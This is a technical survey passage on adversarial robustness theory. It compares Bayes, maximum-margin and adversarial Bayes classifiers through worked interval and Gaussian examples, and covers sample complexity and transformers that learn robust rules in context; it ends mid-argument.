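# Bayes-optimal and maximum-margin classifiers as benchmarks for adversarial robustness

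## The two ideal classifiers and their robust versions

A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed set of classes. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, and adversarial robustness is a classifier's ability to withstand such alterations. A trained classifier can lack this robustness because the classes lie so close together, or overlap so much, that no classifier could do better, or because training did not find a better classifier that exists. To tell these cases apart, researchers compare the trained classifier with one of two ideals. The Bayes classifier has the lowest error rate possible for the distribution of the data, and the maximum-margin classifier keeps its decision boundary as far from the data as it can.

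The problem of adversarial robustness predates deep learning, and *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) traces it to at least 2005. Interest grew sharply after Szegedy and colleagues published pairs of images in 2013 that look the same to a person but get different labels from a neural network. *On The Existence of The Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2021) gives an example in which a slight change to a picture of a dog makes the network label it a hand-blower. Defences have improved, but accuracy under attack is still far below accuracy on unaltered images. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, *A Notion of Uniqueness for the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) cites over 99% accuracy on unaltered images, but 71% for a robustly trained network when an attacker may shift every colour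 value by up to 8/255 of its range.

### Standard risk and the Bayes classifier

Take two classes, 0 and 1, with a known distribution. For any set S of inputs, let ρ₀(S) be the probability that an input belongs to class 0 and lies in S, and let ρ₁(S) be the same for class 1. A classifier then amounts to a region A in which it predicts 1; on the complement, B, it predicts 0. It errs on class-0 inputs inside A and on class-1 inputs inside B. Its standard risk, the probability of an error on an unperturbed input, is therefore

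standard risk = ρ₀(A) + ρ₁(B).

A Bayes classifier is one with the lowest standard risk. It can be found one point at a time, because the risk is a sum of separate contributions from each point. A point x in A contributes the probability of class 0 at x, and a point in B contributes the probability of class 1. Assigning each point to its more probable class therefore minimizes the risk. A distribution can have many Bayes classifiers, because either label will do where the two classes are equally probable, as Frank notes, and the label does not affect standard risk where there are no data.

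In a simple one-dimensional example, class 0 is uniform on [0,1], class 1 is uniform on [2,4], and each class supplies half of the inputs. The input density is therefore 1/2 on class 0's interval and 1/4 on class 1's. A classifier that predicts 0 below a threshold t and 1 above it separates the classes completely for any t from 1 to 2, so its standard risk is zero. All of these classifiers are Bayes classifiers, and standard risk does not distinguish t = 1.5 from t = 1.01.

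### Adversarial risk

Now suppose that an adversary knows the classifier and can move each input by up to a distance ε, the perturbation radius, before the classifier receives it. A norm measures this distance. The ℓ2 norm gives ordinary Euclidean distance, and the ℓ∞ norm gives the largest change in any single coordinate, as in the CIFAR-10 figure above. The two are equal on the number line. The adversarial risk is the probability that some move within the radius makes the classifier output a label different from the one the input had before the move.

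Awasthi and colleagues express this risk with enlarged regions. Let A^ε contain every point within distance ε of A, and B^ε every point within distance ε of B. The adversary can defeat the classifier on a class-0 input exactly when the input lies in A^ε, since a permitted move then ends inside A. For a class-1 input the condition is that it lies in B^ε. Hence

adversarial risk = ρ₀(A^ε) + ρ₁(B^ε).

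With ε = 0, the adversarial risk equals the standard risk. With a threshold t, the adversary succeeds on class-0 inputs above t − ε and on class-1 inputs below t + ε. At ε = 0.5, the Bayes classifiers of the example differ in adversarial risk. If t = 1, the adversary can cause errors on every class-0 input above 0.5, which is half of that class and 25% of all inputs. If t = 2, it can cause errors on class-1 inputs between 2 and 2.5, and the adversarial risk is 12.5%. The adversarial risk is zero only for t = 1.5.

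Since A^ε contains A, the term ρ₀(A^ε) equals ρ₀(A) plus the probability of class-0 inputs that lie outside A but within ε of it. Such inputs receive the right label when nobody touches them and the wrong one after an attack. The class-1 term splits in the same way, so

adversarial risk = standard risk + boundary risk,

where boundary risk is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly and yet an adversary can push that input across the decision boundary. For thresholds from 1 to 2 in the example, the whole of the adversarial risk is boundary risk. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, built a training method called TRADES on this identity. Its objective has one term for accuracy and another that pushes the decision boundary away from the data.

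Reducing one of the two parts can increase the other, and Zhang and colleagues constructed an extreme case. Inputs are uniform on [0,1], and the true label alternates between strips of width ε. The Bayes classifier labels every strip correctly, so its standard risk is zero. But every input lies within ε of a strip with the other label, so its boundary risk is 100%. A classifier that always predicts 1 is wrong on half of the inputs and has no boundary for the adversary to cross, so its standard and adversarial risks are both 50%. No classifier has a lower adversarial risk on this distribution.

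### The maximum-margin classifier and the hard-margin SVM

The input margin of a correctly classified input is its distance to the nearest point with a different prediction. *Revisiting Adversarial Risk* (Suggala, Prasad and colleagues, 2019) writes it as the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the sign of the classifier's score. Boundary risk is then the probability that an input is classified correctly and has an input margin of at most ε (ignoring inputs whose margin is exactly ε, which have probability zero in the example).

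Within a stated class of classifiers, a maximum-margin classifier is one whose smallest input margin over the data is largest. In the example, a threshold t has a smallest margin of t − 1 on the class-0 side and 2 − t on the class-1 side. The smaller of the two is largest at t = 1.5, where both equal 0.5, so 1.5 was the only threshold whose adversarial risk stayed zero at ε = 0.5. On separable data, a classifier's adversarial risk stays zero up to a radius equal to its smallest margin, and a maximum-margin classifier has the largest such radius in its class.

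For linear classifiers the maximum margin leads to a tractable optimisation problem, which Boser, Guyon and Vapnik (1992), in *A Training Algorithm for Optimal Margin Classifiers*, set out as follows. A linear classifier computes a score w·x + b and predicts from its sign, so it is convenient to call the classes y = −1 and y = +1. The Euclidean distance from x to the hyperplane where the score is zero is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. Doubling both w and b leaves the hyperplane where it was, which means that the scale is free. One can fix it by requiring y(w·x + b) = 1 for the training points nearest the hyperplane. Their distance from it is then 1/‖w‖, and the widest margin goes with the shortest w. The hard-margin linear support vector machine (SVM), a problem that also has a reading as robust optimisation, is therefore the solution to

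minimise ‖w‖ subject to y(w·x + b) ≥ 1 for every training point (x, y).

Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, describe the solution as the unique hyperplane with maximal margin. It depends only on the support vectors, the training points for which the constraint holds with equality. In the example, the binding constraints are −(w + b) ≥ 1, from x = 1, and 2w + b ≥ 1, from x = 2. The smallest w that satisfies both is 2, with b = −3, which puts the boundary at x = 1.5 and gives a margin of 1/2.

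This calculation uses the exact ends of the two intervals. A real training set is a sample, so its SVM boundary depends on which points were drawn. With nine inputs from each class, the largest class-0 input averages 0.9 and the smallest class-1 input averages 2.2, so the average threshold is 1.55.

Dependence on the nearest points is also a weakness. Boser and colleagues observe that maximising the margin amounts to minimising the maximum loss over the training points, whereas many other methods minimise an average, and that the boundary is very sensitive to atypical points close to it. A single class-0 point at 1.3 would move the ideal threshold from 1.5 to 1.65, however many ordinary points the training set held. They suggest using the method to find and remove atypical points. If no hyperplane separates the training set, the hard-margin problem has no solution. To handle this case, Cortes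 and Vapnik introduced the soft-margin SVM, which permits violations of the constraints but penalises them.

### When the radius exceeds the margin

At ε = 0.6 the adversary can cross more than half of the gap between the classes, so no threshold has zero adversarial risk. At t = 1.5 the exposed inputs are those of class 0 above 0.9, which make up 5% of all inputs, and those of class 1 below 2.1, which make up 2.5%, for a total risk of 7.5%. Moving the threshold right by a small step d protects class-0 inputs with probability d/2 and exposes class-1 inputs with probability d/4, because class 1 is half as dense. The risk therefore falls until t = 1.6, where the last class-0 input is out of reach. The adversarial risk there is 5%, all of it from class-1 inputs between 2 and 2.2.

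So the maximum-margin threshold is no longer the best one, because it depends only on where each class ends and not on how densely inputs are distributed within the class. These densities don't matter when some threshold can protect every input, but when every threshold leaves some inputs open to attack, the best threshold depends on them because they determine which inputs to give up.

The adversarial Bayes classifier is the classifier with the lowest adversarial risk at a given norm and radius. At ε = 0.6, the threshold 1.6 is such a classifier. We can prove this by pairing each class-1 input 2 + s, for s between 0 and 0.2, with the class-0 input 0.9 + s/2. The pairing uses 5% of the probability from each class, and partners are at most 1.2 apart. The adversary can therefore move both partners to the point halfway between them, where any label is wrong for one of the two. So no classifier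 of any shape can have an adversarial risk below 5%. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport* (Bhagoji, 2019) generalizes this argument by showing that, for a suitably chosen cost function, the minimum cost of transporting one class onto the other determines the lowest adversarial risk that any classifier can have.

Outside simple cases, the adversarial Bayes classifier is much harder to find than the Bayes classifier, because its prediction can't be chosen separately at each point. In the earlier example with ε = 0.6 and t = 1.5, changing the prediction at the single point 1.55 from 1 to 0 raises the adversarial risk from 7.5% to 8.75%. The change doesn't reduce errors on class 0, because the adversary can still move those inputs to points between 1.5 and 1.55. It adds errors on class 1, because inputs up to 2.15 can now reach a point with prediction 0, where before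 only inputs up to 2.1 could. But changing the prediction on the whole stretch from 1.5 to 1.6 lowers the risk to 5%. The best prediction at 1.55 therefore depends on the predictions around it, even though there are no data at or near 1.55.

According to Awasthi and colleagues, the main obstacle is that the adversarial loss at an input depends on the predictions throughout the ball of radius ε around it, so one has to reason about the pattern of predictions over the whole input space. A minimiser exists under broad conditions, though it need not be unique. But according to *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (2020), there was still no general technique for minimising adversarial risk comparable to the one that yields the Bayes classifier.

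The difficulty disappears under a margin condition, stated by Suggala and colleagues, that makes a Bayes classifier robust as well. The condition requires that, with probability one, the classifier's prediction stays the same everywhere within ε of an input. The threshold 1.5 meets this condition up to ε = 0.5. Beyond that radius no Bayes classifier in the example meets it, and beyond ε = 1 robustness also requires giving up some standard accuracy. At ε = 1.2 the adversarial Bayes classifier has its threshold at 2.2, inside class 1. Its standard risk is 5% and its boundary risk is 30%, for an adversarial risk of 35%. The lowest adversarial risk for any classifier with zero standard risk at this radius is 40%.

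Adversarial risk of five thresholds in the two-interval example:

| Threshold | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 0.6 | ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 25% | 30% | 55% |
| 1.5 (maximum margin) | 0% | 0% | 7.5% | 52.5% |
| 1.6 | 0% | 2.5% | 5% | 50% |
| 2.0 | 0% | 12.5% | 15% | 40% |
| 2.2 | 5% | 17.5% | 20% | 35% |

At ε = 1.2, the maximum-margin threshold does worse than a classifier that always predicts 1, which has an adversarial risk of 50% at every radius.

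### What counts as a successful attack

Researchers count an attack as successful either when it changes the prediction or when the prediction is wrong after the perturbation. Adversarial risk, as defined above, uses the second criterion. The two criteria agree on inputs that the classifier initially labels correctly, at least when the perturbed prediction is judged against the original label. They can differ on inputs that it initially misclassifies. For example, a classifier that always predicts 1 is perfectly robust by the first criterion because its prediction never changes, even though it is wrong half of the time.

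The same effect is milder with threshold 2.2 at ε = 1.2. The adversary can change the prediction on 35% of inputs, but this includes the 5% that are class-1 inputs between 2 and 2.2, which the classifier already gets wrong, so changing the prediction corrects it. Boundary risk excludes these inputs, so it is 30%. Zhang, Peng and Yang (2026) bound the gap between the two quantities in *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks*. They add the probability that the prediction can change to the classifier's excess standard risk over the Bayes classifier. They prove that the classifier's adversarial risk exceeds the Bayes classifier's standard risk by at least half of this sum and at most the full sum. Here the sum is 40% and the adversarial excess is 35%.

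A perturbation may change the right answer, which makes it hard to define a "wrong" one. At ε = 1.2 the adversary can move a class-0 input from 1 to 2.2, well inside the interval where only class 1 occurs. A classifier that assigns the moved input to class 1 is arguably right. Suggala and colleagues object to the usual definition for this reason, and show altered images whose true label has changed. They propose to count a perturbation as adversarial only if a reference classifier, such as human vision, gives the same label before and after. They prove that if the reference is a Bayes classifier, then the classifiers that minimise standard risk and this revised adversarial risk together are also Bayes classifiers, and accuracy no longer conflicts with robustness.

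Diochnos and colleagues prefer to compare the prediction with the true label of the perturbed input. Under this definition, the Bayes classifier in the alternating-strips example is right at every point the adversary can reach, so its adversarial risk drops from 100% to zero. But as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, labels for perturbed inputs are usually missing, so nobody can measure this risk in practice. Most work keeps the original label and assumes the radius is small enough that the true class does not change. How far one can trust a lower bound on adversarial risk depends on that assumption, so a bound that comes from large perturbations deserves some suspicion.

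### The two questions for a benchmark

With these definitions, the comparison between a trained classifier and an ideal one becomes two questions. How low can adversarial risk go on this distribution at this radius? And how far above that minimum does the trained classifier lie? Zhang, Peng and Yang write the answers as two parts of one sum. The amount by which a classifier's adversarial risk exceeds the ordinary Bayes risk (the standard risk of the Bayes classifier) equals

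(its adversarial risk − the lowest possible adversarial risk) + (the lowest possible adversarial risk − the ordinary Bayes risk).

The first bracket is the shortfall of the particular classifier. The second is the error due to the adversary's presence, which no training method can remove. For the threshold 1.5 at ε = 0.6, the total of 7.5% consists of a shortfall of 2.5% and an unavoidable 5%.

We should expect a shortfall in practice. Minimising the 0-1 loss (one for an error, zero otherwise) is NP-hard in general even without an adversary, as Zhang and colleagues note, so training minimises a smoother substitute, using a finite sample and usually an approximate search for the worst perturbation. A lower bound on adversarial risk can hold for every classifier, however it was trained. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025)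 extends such bounds beyond two classes and beyond the 0-1 loss, and shows that a bound for the 0-1 loss also holds for the adversarial risk of a model trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for neural networks.

The distribution of real images is unknown, so both answers are estimates. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) estimated the lowest achievable adversarial risk on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, at 8.28% for ℓ∞ perturbations of 0.3. The robustly trained network of Madry and colleagues had a risk of 10.70%, which left little room for improvement. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the corresponding figures were 18.13% and 52.96%. The estimates rest on concentration of measure, the tendency of most inputs to lie near any sizeable region where a classifier errs. Concentration could not account for the CIFAR-10 gap, so either a much more robust classifier was possible or some other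 property of the data prevented it.

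## Two Gaussian classes: both optima in closed form

The two-interval example had one dimension and a gap between the classes. Gaussian classes can have any number of dimensions and overlap everywhere, but the Bayes classifier and the adversarial Bayes classifier still have short formulas. The maximum-margin classifier does not apply here because a Gaussian density is positive at every point, so no boundary can be a positive distance from all possible data.

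The label y is +1 with probability π and −1 otherwise. Given y, the input x follows the Gaussian distribution N(yμ, I), which has mean yμ and independent coordinates with variance 1. The two classes therefore form round clouds centred at μ and −μ. If the coordinates share a different variance, rescaling the inputs makes it 1.

### The Bayes rule

At a point x, class +1 has weight π·exp(−‖x − μ‖²/2) and class −1 has weight (1 − π)·exp(−‖x + μ‖²/2), up to a factor that both share. The terms ‖x‖² and ‖μ‖² cancel in the ratio of the two weights, and its logarithm is 2x·μ − q, where q = ln((1 − π)/π). The Bayes classifier predicts +1 when this logarithm is positive:

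Bayes rule = sign(x·μ − q/2).

Its boundary is a hyperplane perpendicular to μ, so only the position of the input along μ matters. Write m for ‖μ‖ and s for x·μ/m. In class +1, s is normal with mean m and variance 1, and in class −1 its mean is −m. The Bayes rule predicts +1 when s exceeds the threshold t = q/(2m). For any threshold t,

standard risk = π·Φ(t − m) + (1 − π)·Φ(−t − m),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below z. With equal classes, q is zero, the boundary passes halfway between the centres, and the risk is Φ(−m).

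### The robust rule

Now let the adversary move each input by up to ε in the ℓ2 norm. The most damaging move against a threshold on s is a step of length ε straight along μ towards the other class. This has the same effect on the error rate as bringing each class mean closer to the origin by ε. The adversarial risk of a threshold is therefore its standard risk for two classes with means m − ε and −(m − ε), and the best threshold is the Bayes threshold for that closer pair, q/(2(m − ε)). In terms of x, the rule is

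robust rule = sign(x·μ(1 − ε/‖μ‖)₊ − q/2),

where the subscript + replaces a negative number with zero. Once ε reaches ‖μ‖, the input has no influence and the rule always predicts the more common class.

The comparison so far covers only thresholds along μ, but no classifier, even one with a curved boundary, has a lower adversarial risk than the robust rule. *Sharp Statistical Guarantees for Adversarially Robust Gaussian Classification* (Dan, Wei and Ravikumar, 2020) uses a short argument to show this. An adversary who knows nothing about the classifier can move every class +1 input by ε towards −μ and every class −1 input by ε towards μ. The moved inputs come from the closer pair of Gaussians, and no classifier has a lower error on them than the Bayes rule for that pair. A better-informed adversary can do at least as much damage, so every classifier has an adversarial risk at least as high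 as the Bayes risk of the closer pair. The robust rule attains this value.

Dobriban, Hassani, Hong and Robey derived the rule for unequal classes differently in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*. They take any classifier and consider the region where it predicts −1, which is where it errs on class +1. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, among all regions with a given Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when expanded by ε in every direction. Replacing the region with a half-space of equal probability therefore leaves the standard error on class +1 unchanged and cannot raise the adversarial error. The same replacement works for the other class.

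But the two half-spaces come from separate replacements, so they may not fit together into one classifier. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the half-space along μ has the most probability under one class for a given probability under the other, so the two half-spaces together cover the whole space. Shrinking them until they only touch gives a valid classifier and can only reduce the errors. The last step is to find the best threshold, as above.

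The longer proof gives a stronger result: for any classifier, there is a threshold along μ whose standard and adversarial risks are both at least as low. Varying this one threshold is therefore enough to trace the best possible trade-off between the two risks, which no deep network, training method or amount of data can improve.

Dobriban and colleagues also ask what a nearly optimal classifier can look like. They use robust isoperimetry, a refinement of the isoperimetric inequality under which a region close to the isoperimetric minimum must itself be close to a half-space. "Robust" here describes the inequality, not robustness to an adversary. They apply this result to one-dimensional classifiers whose regions are unions of intervals. If the adversarial risk of such a classifier is close to the ordinary Bayes risk, its regions must be close to half-lines.

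### Equal and unequal classes

When the two classes are equally likely, both thresholds are zero, so the Bayes rule is also the robust rule at every radius below ‖μ‖. Beyond ‖μ‖, its adversarial risk exceeds 50%, and a constant prediction does better. For ‖μ‖ = 2 and ε = 0.5, its standard risk is Φ(−2) = 2.3% and its adversarial risk is Φ(−1.5) = 6.7%. The attack nearly triples the risk, but no other classifier has a lower adversarial risk at this radius.

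The Bayes and robust rules have different thresholds when the classes are not equally likely. Suppose class +1 supplies 90% of the inputs, so that q = −2.20. The Bayes threshold is then −0.55, on the side of the rare class, and the robust threshold is further out, at −0.73. Moving from the Bayes threshold to the robust one raises standard risk from 1.22% to 1.31% and lowers adversarial risk from 3.53% to 3.37%. The adversarial risk of the Bayes rule exceeds its standard risk by 2.31 percentage points. In the earlier decomposition, 2.15 of these points are unavoidable and 0.16 come from using the Bayes threshold instead of the robust one.

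The threshold moves because the attack weakens the evidence from the input but leaves the class proportions as they were. In the closer pair of Gaussians, one unit of distance along μ changes the log-odds by 2(m − ε) instead of 2m, so the input has to lie further out before it outweighs a prior of nine to one. Dobriban and colleagues describe this as an amplified class imbalance, with q growing to q/(1 − ε/‖μ‖). At larger radii the effect is no longer small:

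| Radius ε | Robust threshold | Standard risk of the robust rule | Adversarial risk of the robust rule | Adversarial risk of the Bayes rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.55 | 1.22% | 1.22% | 1.22% |
| 0.5 | −0.73 | 1.31% | 3.37% | 3.53% |
| 1.0 | −1.10 | 1.92% | 7.01% | 8.72% |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 5.78% | 9.87% | 18.4% |

A classifier that always predicts +1 has an adversarial risk of 10% at every radius. At ε = 1.5, the Bayes rule's risk is much higher than this, and the robust rule's is barely lower.

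Replacing the Bayes rule with the robust rule lowers the overall adversarial risk but raises the adversarial error on the rare class. At ε = 0.5, the adversarial error falls from 2.0% to 1.3% on the common class and rises from 17.1% to 22.1% on the rare class. If the rare class is the one that matters, as in screening for a disease, a lower overall adversarial risk may be no improvement. The quantity to minimise should then weight the two kinds of error by how serious they are, which changes q and therefore both thresholds.

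With three classes, the robust rule can change abruptly as the class proportions change. In one example, the classes are Gaussians with variance 1 and means −1, 0 and 1, the two outer classes are equally common, and the rule predicts the middle class between two thresholds. Without an adversary, the Bayes rule starts predicting the middle class when it makes up about 23% of the inputs, and the interval grows from zero width as that share rises. With ε = 0.3, under the formulas of Dobriban and colleagues, the best rule does not predict the middle class until its share reaches about 41%. The best interval then jumps from nothing to [−1.37, 1.37]. The adversary can push every middle-class input out of an interval narrower than 2ε, and can also push outer-class inputs into it. Dobriban and colleagues conjecture that no rule of another shape does better, and prove this when the middle class is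 rare enough, but the question is open in general.

### When the adversary may change every coordinate

Equal classes do not guarantee agreement between the two rules under other norms. An ℓ∞ adversary may change each coordinate by up to ε, and so can lower a linear score w·x by as much as ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. (The ℓ1 norm is the dual norm of ℓ∞.) With equal classes and a boundary through the origin, the adversarial risk of a linear classifier is Φ of minus

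(w·μ − ε‖w‖₁) / ‖w‖₂.

A coordinate with mean μⱼ > 0 and positive weight contributes wⱼ(μⱼ − ε) to the numerator. If μⱼ is below ε, the adversary can more than cancel the signal, so the contribution is negative and the best weight is zero. Otherwise, the best weight is proportional to μⱼ − ε. This operation, called soft-thresholding, moves every entry of μ towards zero by ε and stops at zero. Dobriban and colleagues prove that, for any class proportions, the best linear classifier uses the soft-thresholded mean as its weight vector and keeps the offset q/2.

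Take equal classes with one coordinate of mean 1, a hundred coordinates of mean 0.1, and ε = 0.1. The hundred weak coordinates are worth as much together as the strong one, since each group contributes 1 to ‖μ‖². The Bayes rule uses them all, and its standard risk is Φ(−√2) = 7.9%. Its weights add up to 11, so the adversary can lower the score by 1.1 from an average of 2, and the adversarial risk is 26.2%. The robust rule discards the weak coordinates, because the adversary can reduce each of their means to zero. Only the strong coordinate remains:

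| Rule | Standard risk | Adversarial risk |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes rule, all 101 coordinates | 7.9% | 26.2% |
| Robust rule, strong coordinate only | 15.9% | 18.4% |

No nonlinear classifier improves on 18.4%, because the adversary can move each coordinate by 0.1 towards the other class. The weak means then become zero and the strong ones become 0.9 and −0.9, which gives a Bayes risk of Φ(−0.9) = 18.4%. Bhagoji's transport argument also shows that linear classifiers are optimal for equal Gaussian classes under a wide range of norms. So accuracy and robustness conflict here even though the classes are balanced, and optimizing for robustness doubles the standard risk, a far larger increase than in the ℓ2 example. The same pattern of one strong feature and many weak ones leads to a more general bound on what an accurate classifier can achieve under attack.

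### Features with different amounts of noise

A similar conflict appears under the ℓ2 norm if some features are noisier than others. Let both classes have the same covariance matrix Σ in place of the identity. (If their covariances differ, the Bayes boundary is generally curved.) For equal classes the Bayes rule weights the input by Σ⁻¹μ, which divides the mean of each independent feature by its variance. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, gives the robust weights as

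(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ, with τ chosen so that τ‖(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ‖₂ equals the perturbation radius,

and credits closely related formulas to Bhagoji and to Dan and colleagues. The number τ acts as extra variance added to every feature. It is zero without an adversary and grows with the radius.

In one example, the first feature has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and the second has mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.2. The second feature has the higher ratio of mean to standard deviation, and the Bayes rule gives it more than six times the weight of the first. An adversary with radius 0.5 can reduce the second feature's mean to zero. For this radius, the formula gives τ = 0.17, and the second feature gets only 1.4 times the weight of the first. Standard risk rises from 0.07% to 0.47%, while adversarial risk falls from 11.0% to 3.8%.

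When Σ is the identity, adding τ rescales all the weights equally and does not move the boundary. This is why the two optima did not conflict for round clouds with equal classes. Their agreement depends on equal class sizes, equal noise in every direction and an adversary with equal reach in every direction.

### Learning the rule from samples

All these formulas assume that μ is known, but a learner has to estimate it, usually by averaging y·x over labelled samples. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt et al., 2018) studies how many samples this takes when μ has length about √d in d dimensions. It sets the noise level so that one sample is enough for good standard accuracy, and shows that low adversarial risk under ℓ∞ attacks takes significantly more. The sample average does become robust with enough samples, and the lecture notes *Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023)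 give the number needed as at least of order √d.

The mechanism is easiest to see with an ℓ2 adversary. Suppose d = 10,000, the noise has variance 1 in each coordinate, ‖μ‖ = 100 and the attack radius is 98. A learner who knows μ has an adversarial risk of Φ(−2) = 2.3%. A learner who estimates μ from a single sample uses y·x, which equals μ plus a noise vector that is also about 100 long and nearly perpendicular to μ, so the estimated direction is off by about 45 degrees. Along this direction the class means are still about 71 standard deviations from the boundary, so standard risk is practically zero. But the attack can move inputs by 98, so it succeeds nearly every time.

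Averaging n samples shrinks the noise vector to a length of about 100/√n. The distance from mean to boundary is then roughly 100 − 50/n, which must exceed 98 by a reasonable amount. The adversarial risk is about 48% with 25 samples, 16% with 50, and 7% with 100, which is √d. In general, estimation error reduces the distance by about √d/(2n), so n has to grow in proportion to √d to keep this reduction fixed.

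The number of samples needed for robustness depends heavily on the radius. The attack in the example removes 98% of the signal, so even a small error in direction makes the classifier fail. If the radius were 50, one sample would leave a distance of 71 − 50 = 21 standard deviations, and the adversarial risk would also be practically zero. In this ℓ2 example, robustness takes many more samples only when the attack is almost strong enough to make classification impossible.

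For balanced Gaussian classes, Dan and colleagues gave sharp minimax bounds on the excess risk, meaning the excess over the robust optimum, which is the shortfall in the earlier decomposition. Such a bound gives the smallest excess that any learning method can guarantee for the hardest distribution in a family. They also supply an estimator.

Dobriban and colleagues give a cruder guarantee that does not assume Gaussian data. For some constant C, with probability at least 1 − exp(C(p − δ²n)), the adversarial risk measured on n samples is within δ of the true adversarial risk simultaneously for all linear classifiers in p dimensions. The guarantee is informative when n exceeds a multiple of p/δ². The required sample size grows with p, rather than with √p as in the Gaussian example, because the guarantee has to cover every linear classifier on every distribution.

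The choice of training loss also matters when data are finite. With unlimited data, equal Gaussian classes and a boundary fixed through the origin, minimising the adversarial version of any strictly decreasing loss gives the robust direction. In a simulation with five coordinates of mean 0.5, Dobriban and colleagues trained linear classifiers against an ℓ∞ adversary and measured the gap between adversarial and standard risk. As the sample grew, the gap remained large with a linear loss, for which the solution is the soft-thresholded sample mean, but shrank with the hinge loss, which is zero once a point is correctly classified by a large enough margin. The gap alone is a poor measure of quality, though, because a classifier that ignores its input has no gap.

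### A transformer that infers the robust rule from examples

Kumano asks whether one trained model can find the robust rule for many Gaussian problems without retraining. A transformer is a neural network that processes each item in a sequence using information from the others. For in-context learning, the sequence contains labelled examples, called demonstrations, followed by a new input, whose label the network predicts with its parameters fixed. Kumano uses a linear transformer, a simplified version common in theoretical work. For fixed demonstrations, it outputs a score that is linear in the new input.

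Each task in the study consists of two equally common Gaussian classes. All tasks share the same mean and covariance up to a random rotation, so the network can learn this shared structure in advance but must infer each task's orientation from the demonstrations. During adversarial training, an ℓ2 adversary perturbs the new input but not the demonstrations.

A network with L layers can produce combinations of μ, Σμ, …, Σᴸ⁻¹μ, because each layer after the first adds another multiplication by Σ. The robust direction (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ is a combination of the first r of these vectors, where r is the number of distinct noise levels among the directions that carry signal. Kumano proves that with at least r layers, the adversarial risk exceeds the robust optimum by at most order 1/√T + 1/N, where T is the number of training tasks and N is the number of demonstrations per task. The constants depend on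 the dimension and the distribution, and the proof assumes that training finds a global minimum of the loss. A separate result covers gradient-based training, but only for two layers with all but one of the matrices held fixed.

Given unlimited tasks and demonstrations, standard training converges to the Bayes direction Σ⁻¹μ. If r = 1, which includes the round clouds, this is also the robust direction, so adversarial training brings no benefit. If r is 2 or more, a fixed gap in adversarial risk remains no matter how much data is used for training. In the example with two unequally noisy features, the adversarial risk is 11.0% after standard training and 3.8% for the robust direction. Adversarial training closes this gap but raises the standard risk to 0.47%.

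Kumano concludes that adversarial training appears necessary for linear transformers to become robust in this way. This goes somewhat further than the theorem, which concerns the ordinary loss without a penalty. Kumano also shows that the robust direction for a single task solves a non-adversarial problem with an ℓ2 penalty of strength τ on the weights, so standard training with a suitable penalty might reach it too.

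In simulations with 100 dimensions and r = 10, an adversarially trained network with ten layers essentially reached the robust optimum. One with two layers came close, so r layers are sufficient but not always necessary. A ten-layer network with standard training stayed far from the optimum. Kumano also tested six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on pairs of image classes that were absent from training. On Caltech-256, a collection of object photographs, adversarial training raised accuracy under attack from 23.8% to 62.4% and lowered clean accuracy from 78.0% to 74.6%. On Tiny ImageNet, it raised accuracy under attack from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. The optimum for these images is unknown, so it is unclear how much further the results could improve.

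The transformer needs about as many demonstrations as the sample average did. Kumano proves that, for a fixed excess over the respective optimum and a large dimension d, one demonstration is enough for standard prediction, while robust prediction takes a number proportional to √d, even with extra layers. The proof constructs exponentially many tasks whose mean directions differ by small angles, but by enough that using the wrong direction ruins robustness. It then shows that fewer demonstrations carry too little information to tell the tasks apart. The theorem assumes that ‖μ‖ grows like √d and that the attack removes all but a constant amount of it, as in the example with radius 98.

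## One reliable feature and many weak ones

In the Gaussian example with 101 coordinates, the hundred weak coordinates together were only as informative as the strong one. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) studies a distribution in which the weak features together are far more informative than the strong one. A classifier with near-perfect standard accuracy has to rely on the weak features, and a small ℓ∞ perturbation makes them all point to the wrong class.

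The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The first feature, x₁, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. The other d features are Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is of order 1/√d. Given the label, all features are independent. With p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the first feature predicts the label with 95% accuracy, while each weak feature alone predicts it with accuracy Φ(0.03) ≈ 51.2%.

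The average of the weak features has the same mean as each of them, ηy, but a standard deviation of only 1/√d = 0.01. Its mean is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and its sign matches the label with probability Φ(3) = 99.87%.

An ℓ∞ adversary that can change every feature by up to 2η = 0.06 can subtract 0.06y from each weak feature, which moves the feature's mean from 0.03y to −0.03y. The sign of the weak features' average is then wrong 99.87% of the time. The same change cannot flip the sign of x₁, which is always 1 or −1. The perturbation is small compared with x₁ and with the noise in each weak feature, but it is twice the size of each weak feature's mean.

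### A bound for every classifier

The averaging classifier ignores x₁, so one might hope that a cleverer combination of the features would be both accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues prove that none exists. Take any classifier, and let a be its standard error rate on inputs whose first feature matches the label and b its standard error rate on the others. Then

standard risk = p·a + (1 − p)·b.

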